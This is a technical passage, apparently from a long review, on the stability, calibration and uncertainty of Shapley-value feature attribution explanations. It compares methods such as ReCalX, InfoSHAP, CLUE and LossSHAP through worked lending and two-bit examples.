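| x₁ + x₂ | 0.88 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Conditional sampling removes the difference, as it did for the two lending models that agreed on every applicant. Each feature alone is worth 2, the same as both together, so a feature adds 2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. The instability in this example therefore depends on the sampler as well as the models.

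*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) shows that marginal explanations can be unstable when features depend on one another, even if the features are not exactly equal, and illustrates this with features whose relation is almost linear. It also raises the possibility that neural networks agree on one explanation while tree models agree on another. An ensemble with only one type of model could miss this disagreement.

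*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) finds the same contrast for scores that attribute a model's bias between two groups to its features. Two models whose outputs are close on average over real data have similar conditional bias scores, but their marginal bias scores are similar only if the outputs are close on average over a distribution that includes mixed inputs.

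The ensemble disagrees on mixed inputs. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the three models predict 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50, and the epistemic part of the entropy is 0.32 bits. No real case has these feature values, so a user who wants to use ensemble disagreement to bound the change in marginal scores has to measure that disagreement on all mixed inputs, as the two-model bound requires.

### Stable scores with poor or uncertain predictions

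Conversely, epistemic uncertainty can be high even when the explanations agree. Suppose one member of an ensemble computes the logit as x₁ + x₂ and another as x₁ + x₂ − 4. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, they predict 0.88 and 0.12. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are epistemic. Yet both members have feature attributions of (1, 1) on the logit scale, because the difference between their intercepts goes entirely into the base value.

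This depends on the scale. If the user explains probabilities instead of logits, each feature scores 0.19 in the first model and 0.03 in the second, since the second model's probabilities are all close to zero and vary less. Anyone who reports that an ensemble's attributions agree should say which scale they used.

Calibration can fail without changing the ranking of the features. If we multiply every logit by 3, the prediction for this case rises from 0.88 to 0.998, although the outcome still occurs in only 88 per cent of such cases. Every feature's logit score triples, so the order stays the same. The calibrated model that gives every applicant the overall default rate makes predictions that don't depend on the features, so its scores are all zero however often the lender retrains it, and its explanations are perfectly stable.

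### Calibration on the explainer's own inputs

Calibration matters for explanations in a narrower way. LIME and most ways of estimating Shapley values run the model on inputs with some features replaced. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary inputs may be badly calibrated on these. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows how this miscalibration affects two kinds of explanation.

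They write f_S for the model's prediction when the features in S keep their values and the explainer replaces the rest, for example with their means. They measure calibration error as

CE(f_S) = E[ KL( P(Y | f_S(X)) ‖ f_S(X) ) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the actual outcome frequencies among cases that get a certain prediction with the prediction itself.

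Their first theorem concerns global importance. It defines the predictive power v(S) of a feature set as the reduction in the model's cross-entropy loss (the average of −log of the probability given to the true class) when the explainer leaves the features in S alone instead of replacing everything. Then

v(S) = KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S)

Here P_Y gives the overall class frequencies, and f_∅ is the prediction with every feature replaced. I(f_S; Y) is the mutual information between the prediction and the outcome, the number of bits by which the prediction reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The formula follows from splitting each loss in two. The loss with S known is the entropy of the outcome given the prediction, plus the calibration error. The loss with nothing known is the entropy of the outcome, plus the divergence of the baseline prediction from the true class frequencies.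 Subtracting one from the other gives the three terms.

Miscalibration can make an informative feature look harmful. Suppose that half of all borrowers default and the baseline prediction is 0.5, so the first term is zero. Given only the payment record, the model predicts a default probability of 0.99 for half of the borrowers, 80 per cent of whom default, and 0.01 for the other half, 20 per cent of whom default. The prediction carries 0.28 bits of information about default, but the calibration error is 0.62 bits, so the payment record's predictive power is −0.34 bits. If the model predicted 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the predictive power would be 0.28 bits.

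The second theorem concerns the explanation φ(x) of a single prediction. Let φ*(x) be the explanation that the same model would have if it were perfectly calibrated on every perturbed input, and let CE_max be the largest calibration error over all subsets S. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) ‖φ(x) − φ*(x)‖² ≤ 2 CE_max + √( 8 ln(1/δ) )

This bound is too loose to certify any individual explanation. At δ = 0.05, the second term is 4.9, but the mean squared difference on the left can never exceed 4 because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1. The second term also stays the same when the calibration error is zero, even though φ and φ* are then equal by definition. The theorem shows that the relevant calibration error is the one on perturbed inputs, but experiments have to justify correcting it.

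It also does not bound the difference between two retrained models. In the example with x₁ = x₂, suppose that removed features are replaced by their mean of 0. The model 2x₁ then predicts the correct 0.88 or 0.12 when x₁ is kept, and 0.5 when only x₂ is kept. The prediction of 0.5 is also calibrated, since half of all cases are positive. The model 2x₂ is calibrated under every replacement for the same reason. Both models meet the theorem's ideal exactly, but their logit scores are still (2, 0) and (0, 2).

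### Recalibrating for explanations

Calibration on real cases isn't enough. The third model, x₁ + x₂, is calibrated on all of them, but when the explainer keeps x₁ = 1 and replaces x₂ with 0, the logit falls to 1 and the predicted probability to 0.73, even though 88 per cent of cases with x₁ = 1 are positive.

Temperature scaling, the usual fix for miscalibration, divides all logits by a single temperature fitted on held-out data. A temperature above 1 moves predictions towards even odds, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. For this model, the temperature fitted to real cases would be 1, which would leave the predictions unchanged.

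Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX, which uses a separate temperature for each level of perturbation. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, a workshop version of the work, give the algorithm:

1. Take 200 labelled validation cases, and divide the share of replaced features, from 0 to 100 per cent, into ten equal bins.
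2. For each case and each bin, draw ten random feature subsets with a share of replaced features in that bin, and replace the features as the explainer would.
3. Run the model on the resulting 2,000 inputs per bin, and find the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy loss on the true labels.
4. When explaining a prediction, divide the logits for each perturbed input by the temperature of its bin.

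For the model x₁ + x₂, the temperature would be 0.5 when one feature is replaced, which brings the prediction back to 0.88. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature never changes which class has the highest probability, so the model's decisions stay the same.

Decker and colleagues tested ReCalX on tabular data and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured each error on at least 5,000 new cases. The table gives the largest calibration error across perturbation levels for four of their 16 combinations.

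| Model and data | No calibration | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, credit data | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| Tabular ResNet, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |
| ResNet50, images with pixels set to zero | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| ViT, images with pixels set to zero | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |

A single temperature fitted to ordinary inputs made the largest error worse in nine of the 16 combinations. This can happen when a model is underconfident on ordinary inputs and overconfident on perturbed ones, because the temperature that corrects the underconfidence makes the overconfidence worse. ReCalX reduced the largest error in all 16, though by only 7 per cent for the tabular ResNet on credit data. Its temperatures depend on how many features the explainer replaces, not which ones, so the error for a particular subset of features may be larger than these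 averages.

ReCalX can also reorder features, even on the logit scale, where a single temperature cannot. Suppose a model uses income, payment record and job tenure. Its logit is 3 higher when only the payment record is known than when only income is known, but 2 lower when job tenure is also known in both cases. The payment record's Shapley value then exceeds income's by (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. If ReCalX fits a temperature of 3 when two features are replaced and 1 when one is replaced, the difference becomes (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, and income ranks above payment record.

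Whether that is an improvement depends on what the explanation is for. To test the new rankings, Decker and colleagues removed features in order of importance, retrained the model with three seeds and measured the rise in loss. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33 per cent with the ReCalX ranking and by 24 per cent with the original one. Because they retrained the model, this test favours features that carry information about the outcome, even if the original model did not rely on them. An applicant who wants to know how the lender's actual model responds to a changed file has less reason to prefer the recalibrated scores.

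The same goes for the workshop results, in which ReCalX brought explanations closer to the image regions that people consider important. For the DenseNet network, the rank correlation between Shapley values and human annotations rose from 0.164 to 0.240. But if a model recognises boats by the surrounding water, its explanation should highlight the water.

Decker and colleagues tested stability more directly by making tiny changes to 200 images and measuring how far the explanations moved. ReCalX reduced the average movement by between 3 and 23 per cent for all four image networks, all three explanation methods and both ways of replacing pixels. Miscalibration on perturbed inputs is therefore one source of sensitivity to the input, but most of the sensitivity remained.

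A related method, MCal, needs only a model's output logits, so it also works with models available only through a paid interface. In a case study with GPT-4o-mini, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that recalibration raised the score of "hematuria", an informative symptom in a medical exam question. The paper calls for medical experts to validate such explanations before anyone concludes that they are better.

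### Epistemic uncertainty as a warning sign

Epistemic uncertainty can help predict one kind of instability. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) propose using it to decide which cases should get an explanation that takes a lot of computation, or any explanation at all. They trained five kinds of model on four tabular datasets covering wine quality, dry beans, rice varieties and the location of proteins in *E. coli* bacteria. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probability across ensemble members, or across repeated runs of a neural network with random units switched off. For boosted trees, they used the variance from a separate random forest.

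They added increasing amounts of noise to up to 100 test cases per dataset. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of features keep their order, to compare the feature rankings before and after. At each noise level, they averaged τ and the epistemic uncertainty over all cases, then correlated the two averages across levels. Most of these correlations were below −0.6. The correlations were weaker for the protein data and when the noise came from shuffling feature values between cases. On photographs of tomato leaves, the correlation was −1.0.

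These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each is based on at most seven noise levels. More noise makes explanations change more and usually makes ensemble members disagree more. Average explanation stability and average disagreement can therefore have a correlation of −1 even if, at any given noise level, the uncertain cases have explanations just as stable as the others.

A second experiment, which compared individual cases, gives better evidence for the proposal by Mikriukov and colleagues. They sorted the wine, bean and rice test cases into three groups by a random forest's epistemic uncertainty, drew 50 cases from each group and added the same three levels of noise to all of them. In every dataset and at every noise level, SHAP rankings were most stable in the low-uncertainty group, slightly less stable in the middle group and much less stable in the high-uncertainty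 group.

They then pooled 500 cases at ten noise levels and counted an explanation as stable if τ was at least 0.7. The shares for all cases below follow from the precision and recall they report. The last column is the standard deviation of the forest's epistemic uncertainty across test cases, divided by its mean.

| Dataset | Stable, all cases | Stable, least uncertain half | Relative spread of uncertainty |
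|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 0.50 |
| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 1.57 |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 1.44 |

The filter worked well where uncertainty varied a lot between cases, which a user can check before computing any explanations. But it is wasteful, since dropping half of the rice cases discards 43 per cent of the stable explanations. The uncertainty in this experiment also came from the noisy inputs, so the filter worked partly by picking out the noisiest inputs.

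With a neural network and LIME on the wine data, filtering out the most uncertain 70 per cent of cases made the average τ slightly worse, lowering it from 0.747 to 0.722.

The link isn't specific to epistemic uncertainty either. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) found on four datasets that SHAP explanations were generally less robust for cases with high aleatoric uncertainty. A confident prediction also doesn't guarantee a stable feature ranking. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated SHAP runs on a fixed model for confident predictions (probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) and uncertain ones (0.4 to 0.6). Rankings generally varied more for uncertain predictions. But for some confident predictions, they differed as much as randomised rankings would, and on the credit dataset GMSC, confident predictions had the more variable rankings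 for several model classes. The paper's explanation is that when all the SHAP scores are small, the gaps between them can be small too, and minor fluctuations then reorder the features.

Mikriukov and colleagues also claim that explanations of low-uncertainty cases are more faithful to the model, because replacing the top features with their medians changed those predictions more. This comparison is confounded because low-uncertainty cases tend to have extreme predictions, which leave more room for a large change in log-odds even if the explanations of both groups are equally accurate.

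Mikriukov and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the input in all their stability tests, so the tests don't show whether the filter predicts instability under retraining. The filter would fail for the three models with x₁ = x₂, because their epistemic uncertainty is zero on every real case.

### Stable heat maps with failed calibration

Hospitals often use a model on tissue images from scanners and stains that differ from those in its training data. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model, or the rule that turns its output into a prediction, using only the new unlabelled images. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, measured how this affects explanations, accuracy and calibration. They compared 17 methods, including leaving the model unchanged, on five networks and two datasets, for a total of 2,958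 runs. One dataset contains lymph-node images from five hospitals, and the other contains images of nine types of colorectal tissue.

Their stability index averages six measures of agreement between the heat maps before and after adaptation. It equals 1 when the map does not change. They measured accuracy with the AUC, which captures how well a model separates the classes, and calibration with the expected calibration error.

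| Method | Stability index | Change in AUC | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | 1.000 | −0.134 | +0.199 |
| LAME | 1.000 | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| CoTTA | 0.900 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| Tent | 0.849 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| BN-Adapt | 0.786 | −0.016 | +0.010 |

T3A increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy by about 20 percentage points without changing the heat maps. Tent changed the maps considerably, especially on the network EfficientNet-B3, where its index was 0.482, but left average calibration unchanged. Bahumanya and colleagues also counted silent failures, runs in which the AUC changed by less than 0.02 while the calibration error rose by more than 0.05. Of the 54 they found, LAME produced 31 (18 per cent of its 174 runs) and T3A produced 20 (11 per cent of its 174 runs).

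The perfect stability of T3A and LAME is partly built in, as Bahumanya and colleagues acknowledge, because both methods leave the network's internal layers unchanged. T3A builds new class templates from confident test images, and LAME smooths the predicted labels across similar images. An index of exactly 1 suggests that the heat maps describe the original network's output rather than the adapted prediction. If so, a pathologist viewing the map after adaptation sees an explanation of a prediction that the system no longer makes.

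Across all runs, and after accounting for changes in AUC, the rank correlation between stability and the rise in calibration error was only +0.089, meaning that more stable explanations went with slightly worse calibration. This correlation includes the methods with built-in stability, so it is weak evidence about methods that do modify the network.

The ranking of methods also depends on the explainer, as the ranking of networks did in Elangovan and Ting's chest X-ray experiment. In the pathology benchmark, the stability ranking under Integrated Gradients, the main attribution method, had a correlation of 0.56 with the ranking under Grad-CAM.

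### Matching the measurement to the question

| What the user wants to know | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Do about 20 per cent of applicants with a predicted risk of 0.2 default? | Calibration error on ordinary cases |
| Would more data on similar borrowers probably change this prediction? | Epistemic uncertainty for this case |
| Would the applicant get the same reasons after retraining? | Attribution scores across retrained models |
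| Do the probabilities that the explainer collects match real outcome frequencies? | Calibration error on perturbed inputs |

A lender who already has an ensemble can begin to answer the third question by explaining each member separately and comparing the scores. For the three models with x₁ = x₂, each feature's marginal scores are 0, 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1, even though the epistemic uncertainty of the prediction is zero. If the members differ only in their training seed, the comparison doesn't show how much the scores would change with new training data.

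## Choosing what to attribute: entropy instead of the point prediction

Explaining each member of an ensemble shows whether the members rely on the same features, but it doesn't show which features make the outcome hard to predict, because the scores still divide up a point prediction. To explain the uncertainty, we have to change the value function.

In the example from Watson and colleagues of a normal outcome Y with mean X and standard deviation Z, both uniform between 0 and 1, the ordinary scores are x − ½ for X and 0 for Z. With both features known, the entropy of Y in nats is

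H(Y | x, z) = ln z + ½ ln(2πe)

The entropy depends only on z, and the average of ln z over all cases is −1. If the scores divide the difference between a case's entropy and the average entropy, Z gets ln z + 1 and X gets 0. A case with z = 0.9 has 0.89 nats more entropy than average, and a case with z = 0.1 has 1.30 nats less.

Other ways of using entropy in the value function can give X a nonzero score. Suppose the value of a subset is the entropy of Y given only the features in that subset. Learning X then always lowers the entropy, because until we know X we don't know where the distribution is centred. X therefore gets a negative score, and its size does not depend on x.

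### Six value functions and one example

Watson and colleagues compare the options in an idealised setting where we know the true joint distribution of the features and the outcome Y. Let p_S be the distribution of Y when we know only the features in S, p_N the distribution when we know all of them (the complete prediction), and p_∅ the distribution when we know none. The cross-entropy H(p, q) = −Σ_y p(y) log q(y) is the average number of bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from p with a code designed for q.

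| Value function | Worth of S | Question it answers | Total of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction | Mean of p_S | What outcome do we expect if we know only S? | Mean of p_N − mean of p_∅ |
| KL divergence | −KL(p_N ‖ p_S) | How close does S bring us to the complete prediction? | KL(p_N ‖ p_∅) |
| Cross-entropy | −H(p_N, p_S) | How cheaply can we encode this case's outcomes if we know only S? | KL(p_N ‖ p_∅) |
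| Information gain | −H(p_S) | How certain are we if we know only S? | H(p_∅) − H(p_N) |
| Conditional entropy | H(p_S) | How uncertain are we if we know only S? | H(p_N) − H(p_∅) |
| Averaged entropy | Average of H(p_N) over the features outside S | How uncertain do we expect to be once we know everything? | H(p_N) − its average over all cases |

Each total is the worth of the full set minus the worth of the empty set.

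Now let A and B be independent fair bits. If A = 1, the outcome Y is a fair coin flip. If A = 0, Y equals B. When A = 0 and B = 1, Y is certain to be 1. If we know neither bit, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.5. It is still 0.5 if we know only that A = 0, because Y then equals B, which we don't know. If we know only that B = 1, it is 0.75, since half the time Y equals B and half the time it is a coin flip. The table gives the worth of each subset and the resulting scores, in bits except where the worth is the expected prediction.

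| Value function | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| KL divergence | −1 | −1 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Cross-entropy | −1 | −1 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Information gain | −1 | −1 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Conditional entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.59 |
| Averaged entropy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

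Learning A first leaves the conditional entropy unchanged, and learning it after B removes 0.81 bits, so A scores −0.41. Learning B removes 0.19 bits when it comes first and 1 bit when it comes second, so B scores −0.59.

### Closeness to the complete prediction

The KL value function comes from Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, who named the resulting scores SHAP-KL. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, had already used the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy counts all the bits needed to encode the outcome, while the KL divergence counts only the extra bits caused by using a code designed for p_S. The two differ by H(p_N), which is the same for every subset and so cancels out of every difference v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). Proposition 4.1 of Watson and colleagues draws the conclusion that both give the same contributions, and therefore the same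 Shapley values. Feature j's contribution to S is

Σ_y p(y | x) log [ p(y | x_S, x_j) / p(y | x_S) ]

This is the average number of bits that learning x_j saves when we encode outcomes drawn from the complete prediction. When A = 0 and B = 1, the constant H(p_N) is zero, so even the KL and cross-entropy worths of the subsets in the table are identical. When A = 1 and B = 1, Y is a coin flip and the constant is 1 bit. In the order of the table, the KL worths are then 0, 0, −0.21 and 0, and the cross-entropy worths are −1, −1, −1.21 and −1, but both still give the same scores.

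By Proposition 4.2, these scores add up to KL(p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y)), the divergence between the complete prediction and the prediction with no features, so they poorly explain why a prediction is uncertain. When A = 1 and B = 1, the outcome is as uncertain as it can be, but the scores are 0.10 for A and −0.10 for B. They add up to zero because the complete prediction is the same as the prediction with no features. B's score is negative because B = 1 alone moves the prediction towards Y = 1, away from the complete prediction.

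KL scores are suited instead to choosing a few features that preserve the whole predicted distribution. Jethani and colleagues tested this on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. They revealed features in order of score and recorded the log-probability that a second model, trained on partly hidden inputs, gave the true label. SHAP-KL did better on the heart recordings, averaging −0.073 over all shares of revealed features, compared with −0.095 for similar Shapley values that explain only the predicted class. It was slightly ahead on the photographs and slightly behind on the text, with overlapping confidence intervals both times. So the choice of value function made a clear difference on one of the three datasets.

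### Information gain can be negative

Information gain and conditional entropy are the same value function with opposite signs. Proposition 4.3 states that feature j's contribution under information gain is the local mutual information

I(Y; x_j | x_S) = H(Y | x_S) − H(Y | x_S, x_j)

and by Proposition 4.4 the scores add up to I(Y; x) = H(Y) − H(Y | x), the number of bits by which the complete case reduces our uncertainty. Ordinary mutual information averages over all values of the feature and can't be negative. The local version describes one particular value, which may leave us less certain than before.

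Watson and colleagues give an example in which X equals 1 in 80 per cent of cases. Y equals 1 with probability 0.75 if X = 1 and with probability 0.5 if X = 0. Before we know X, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.7, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. Learning that X = 0 raises the entropy to 1 bit, so the local gain is −0.12 bits. Learning that X = 1 gives a gain of 0.07 bits, and the average gain over both values is positive, at 0.03 bits.

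Learning that X = 0 corrects a forecast of 0.7 that was too confident for this case, so X helps the prediction even though its gain is negative. The KL divergence between the new and the old forecast is positive for both values of X (0.13 bits for X = 0 and 0.01 bits for X = 1), and its average is also 0.03 bits.

Blachman (1968), in *The amount of information that y gives about X*, showed that no single measure of what one value tells us can have all the properties of ordinary mutual information. If the information is to add up as we learn one value after another, we must measure it as the reduction in entropy, which can be negative. A measure that is never negative and doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates must instead be the KL divergence between the new and the old forecast, which doesn't add up in this way.

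For a continuous outcome, the choice of coordinates has practical consequences. A lender can model the unpaid amount Y in dollars or take its logarithm, and the two entropies are related by

H(ln Y | x_S) = H(Y | x_S) − E[ ln Y | x_S ]

The entropy scores in dollars therefore equal the entropy scores on the log scale plus the ordinary scores for the expected log amount. A feature that scales losses up without changing their relative spread raises the entropy in dollars but not the entropy of the log amount. The same relation holds for the averaged entropy, while KL scores are the same on both scales. Anyone who reports entropy scores for an amount or a duration should state the scale.

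### Why the averaged entropy gives B nothing

When A = 0 and B = 1, the averaged entropy gives B a score of zero even though B determines the outcome. If we know only that A = 0, the conditional entropy is 1 bit, because Y equals B, which we haven't seen. The averaged entropy is 0, because the complete prediction will be certain whichever value B takes. B scores zero because the averaged entropy depends only on how certain the complete prediction is, and B doesn't affect that.

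Proposition 4.5 gives the gap between the two value functions:

H(Y | x_S) − E[ H(Y | X) | x_S ] = E[ KL( p(Y | X) ‖ p(Y | x_S) ) | x_S ]

The right-hand side is the information that the unknown features still hold about the outcome. In the example, it is 0.5 bits if we know neither bit, 1 bit if we know A, 0.31 bits if we know B, and 0 if we know both. If we treat possible values of the unknown features as ensemble members, the conditional entropy corresponds to the total uncertainty, the averaged entropy to the aleatoric part, and the difference between them to the epistemic part. Here, though, the missing knowledge is about the features, not the model.

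The two value functions also compare the case with different baselines. Conditional-entropy scores add up to H(Y | x) − H(Y), so the baseline is the uncertainty of someone who knows nothing about the case. By Proposition 4.6, averaged-entropy scores add up to

H(Y | x) − H(Y | X)

where the baseline H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty of complete predictions. Koenen and colleagues accordingly read a positive score as a feature that pushes the uncertainty above the population average. For A = 1, B = 1, the conditional-entropy scores are 0.09 and −0.09, which add up to zero because a coin flip is exactly as uncertain as Y was before we knew anything. The averaged-entropy scores are 0.5 and 0, because this case has half a bit more entropy than average and A is the reason.

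A loan officer who has a complete file and asks why this applicant is harder to predict than most should use the averaged entropy. An officer who has an incomplete file and wants to know which missing document would help most needs the conditional entropy. Once the officer knows that A = 0, learning B would remove a full bit of uncertainty, but B scores zero under the averaged entropy. Watson and colleagues list choosing which feature values to collect as a use of their method, but all their experiments use the averaged entropy.

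The main reason to prefer the averaged entropy is computational. It requires only the model's predictions for complete inputs, while the conditional entropy requires p(y | x_S) for every subset of features, which Koenen and colleagues call intractable. This objection is weak for a yes-or-no outcome, because anyone who can sample the unknown features can average the predicted probabilities and take the entropy of that average, using the same model queries as the averaged entropy. The conditional entropy is hard to compute for continuous outcomes, where p(y | x_S) is a mixture of many different densities.

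The conditional entropy and the averaged entropy are easy to confuse because the literature uses v_H for both. Watson and colleagues write v_H for the conditional entropy and v_H* for the averaged entropy, while Koenen and colleagues write v_H for the averaged entropy and call the method InfoSHAP.

### What a contribution of zero tells us

An outcome Y is conditionally independent of a feature X_j given the features in S if, once we know those features, X_j tells us nothing more about Y. Theorem 4.7 of Watson and colleagues connects this idea to zero contributions. It applies to the KL, cross-entropy, information-gain and conditional-entropy value functions, and it has three parts:

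- (a) Y is conditionally independent of X_j given X_S exactly when j's contribution to S is zero in every case.
- (b) If Y is independent of X_j given the particular values x_S, then j's contribution to S is zero in that case.
- (c) The converse of (b) can fail, but the distributions for which it fails have Lebesgue measure zero.

Part (a) holds without exception. The average of j's contribution over all cases equals the ordinary mutual information I(Y; X_j | X_S), which is zero only under conditional independence. Part (b) covers features that matter only in some contexts. In the two-bit example, B is irrelevant once we know that A = 1, so its contribution is zero in that case, although it determines the outcome when A = 0.

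Part (c) allows for coincidences. Suppose X and Z are independent fair bits and Y equals 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. Learning that X = 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, so X is clearly informative. But if Z is also 1, the complete prediction is 0.5, and X's first contribution under the KL value function is

0.5 log(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.5 log(0.4 / 0.6) = 0

The conditional entropy also gives zero, because probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same entropy. "Measure zero" means that such an exact coincidence would have probability zero if we drew the table of probabilities at random from a continuous distribution.

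The published proof of part (c) has a gap. It replaces the logarithms of probability ratios with differences between probabilities, on the grounds that one weighted sum is zero exactly when the other is, which is false in general. If the complete prediction is 0.5 and a feature moves the probability from 0.6 to 0.7, the weighted differences cancel but the weighted logarithms do not. The result still holds for discrete variables with positive probabilities, because the contribution is then an analytic function of the probability table, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The proof does not cover continuous variables.

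Near-coincidences have nonzero probability, and finite samples make them hard to tell from true zeros. Suppose learning X = 1 raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.61. The entropy falls by only 0.006 bits. Even if we know the 0.40 exactly and only have to estimate the 0.61, we need about 10,500 cases with X = 1 before the fall in entropy equals two standard errors, compared with 22 cases for the change in probability. A lender who drops every feature with an entropy contribution near zero could therefore drop one that changes the forecast from "probably repays" to "probably defaults". Checking the expected-prediction scores as well guards against this, because they visibly reflect a change of 0.21 in the probability.

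The theorem doesn't cover the averaged entropy, and the two-bit example shows that part (a) fails for it in both directions. A alone gives no information about Y, yet A's contribution when it comes first is half a bit in size in every case. Y depends on B given A, yet B's contribution is zero in every case and for every subset. Watson and colleagues present the link to conditional independence as a main advantage of the information-theoretic approach, but this link doesn't extend to the scores they compute in practice.

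### What is lost by averaging over orders

The theorem is about a feature's contribution to one particular subset, while a Shapley value averages contributions over all subsets. Watson and colleagues concede that this averaging obscures the otherwise clear meaning of single contributions. For example, A has a conditional-entropy score of −0.41, but learning A removes either nothing or 0.81 bits, depending on whether we already know B.

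*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* gives the main argument for averaging anyway. In a review that calls a film "not heartwarming or entertaining", the word "not" carries no sentiment alone but reverses the meaning of the words after it. A measure that considered each word separately would give "not" almost no attribution. The same would happen to A, which carries no information about Y by itself but makes B decisive.

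Other ways of averaging would not solve the problem, because some questions cannot be answered with one score per feature. Jethani and colleagues describe an example with three features. The first two predict the outcome perfectly together but poorly alone, while the third predicts it almost perfectly alone. The best single feature is therefore the third, but the best pair is the first two. One ranking cannot give both answers, because the feature it ranks first is always in its top two.

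Part of the theorem's meaning remains after averaging. Under the KL and information-gain value functions, a feature's Shapley value averaged over all cases is a weighted average of the mutual informations I(Y; X_j | X_S). The weights are positive and no term is negative, so if a feature's score is zero in every case, each term must be zero and the outcome is conditionally independent of the feature given every subset of the others. A zero score in a single case does not imply this independence, because positive and negative contributions may have cancelled.

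When we compute Shapley values exactly, we also get the single contributions, so users can look at the ones relevant to their decision. Someone with an empty file can use the contribution when the feature comes first, while someone who wants to know what would be lost by deleting one field from a complete file can use the contribution when the feature comes last.

### Changing the input until the model is certain

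Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) explain uncertainty differently in *Getting a CLUE*. Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain. For the case A = 1, B = 1, that change would be setting A to 0, so CLUE and the averaged entropy both pick out A. But CLUE produces an altered case rather than dividing a total among the features as Shapley values do, so it doesn't show how much each changed feature contributes.

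A direct search over inputs could end at an impossible case, such as an applicant with a negative age. CLUE therefore searches through the internal codes of a generative model, a network that learns to turn short codes into realistic inputs. Starting from the code z of the original input x₀, it repeatedly adjusts z to reduce

L(z) = H(Y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

where x(z) is the input that the generative model produces from z, and d measures its distance from the original. For continuous features in tables, the display highlights only those that moved by at least 15 percentile points.

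The search can end in different places and so give different explanations, whereas Shapley values are unique once we fix the value function. For an applicant near even odds, some changes might make default nearly certain and others might make repayment nearly certain, and either would make the outcome more predictable. Antorán and colleagues start the search several times from slightly different codes to obtain several explanations, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends the method to produce a set of explanations within a fixed distance of the original code.

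CLUE also depends on the quality of its generative model. In experiments on handwritten digits, Antorán and colleagues found that when this model was too simple, encoding and decoding an uncertain digit was enough to reduce its entropy. The explanation then highlighted details that the generative model couldn't reproduce, whether or not they had made the classifier uncertain.

CLUE requires an uncertainty estimate with a usable gradient. Watson and colleagues describe it as a method for Bayesian deep learning, but Antorán and colleagues also tried it on ordinary neural networks. Tree ensembles have no usable gradient, whereas the Shapley approach works with any model that outputs probabilities.

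A user study supports CLUE. Antorán and colleagues showed graduate students in machine learning an uncertain case next to a similar certain one and asked whether the model would be certain about a third case. Ten students answered 18 questions for each way of choosing the certain case. They were right 82 per cent of the time when CLUE generated it, 62 per cent when other people chose it or when it was random, and 53 per cent when it came from a single step along the gradient. The study didn't include Shapley values, so it doesn't show whether people understand them better or worse than CLUE's explanations.

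### Explaining the loss when the label is known

LossSHAP, an extension of SHAP, attributes the model's loss on a case whose true outcome y is known. The value of a feature subset S is −log p(y | x_S), the surprise at seeing y when we know only the features in S. The information-theoretic value functions are averages of this loss. The average is the cross-entropy if y is drawn from the model's prediction using all the features, and the conditional entropy if y is drawn from p_S, the prediction using only those in S.

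A lender may have to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so it can't use LossSHAP on new applicants. Watson and colleagues make the same point about online advertising, where someone may make a purchase a week after seeing an advert, which is too late to warn that the audience has changed.

Even when the labels are available, LossSHAP explains why the model did well or badly on a particular outcome, rather than why it was uncertain. Take two cases with A = 1 and B = 1, where the coin flip gave Y = 1 in one and Y = 0 in the other. The features and the uncertainty are identical, but the scores differ. When Y = 1, B lowers the loss by 0.29 bits and A raises it by 0.29. When Y = 0, B raises the loss by 0.5 bits and A lowers it by 0.5. These scores are useful for finding the causes of errors, but they partly reflect the chance result of the coin flip.

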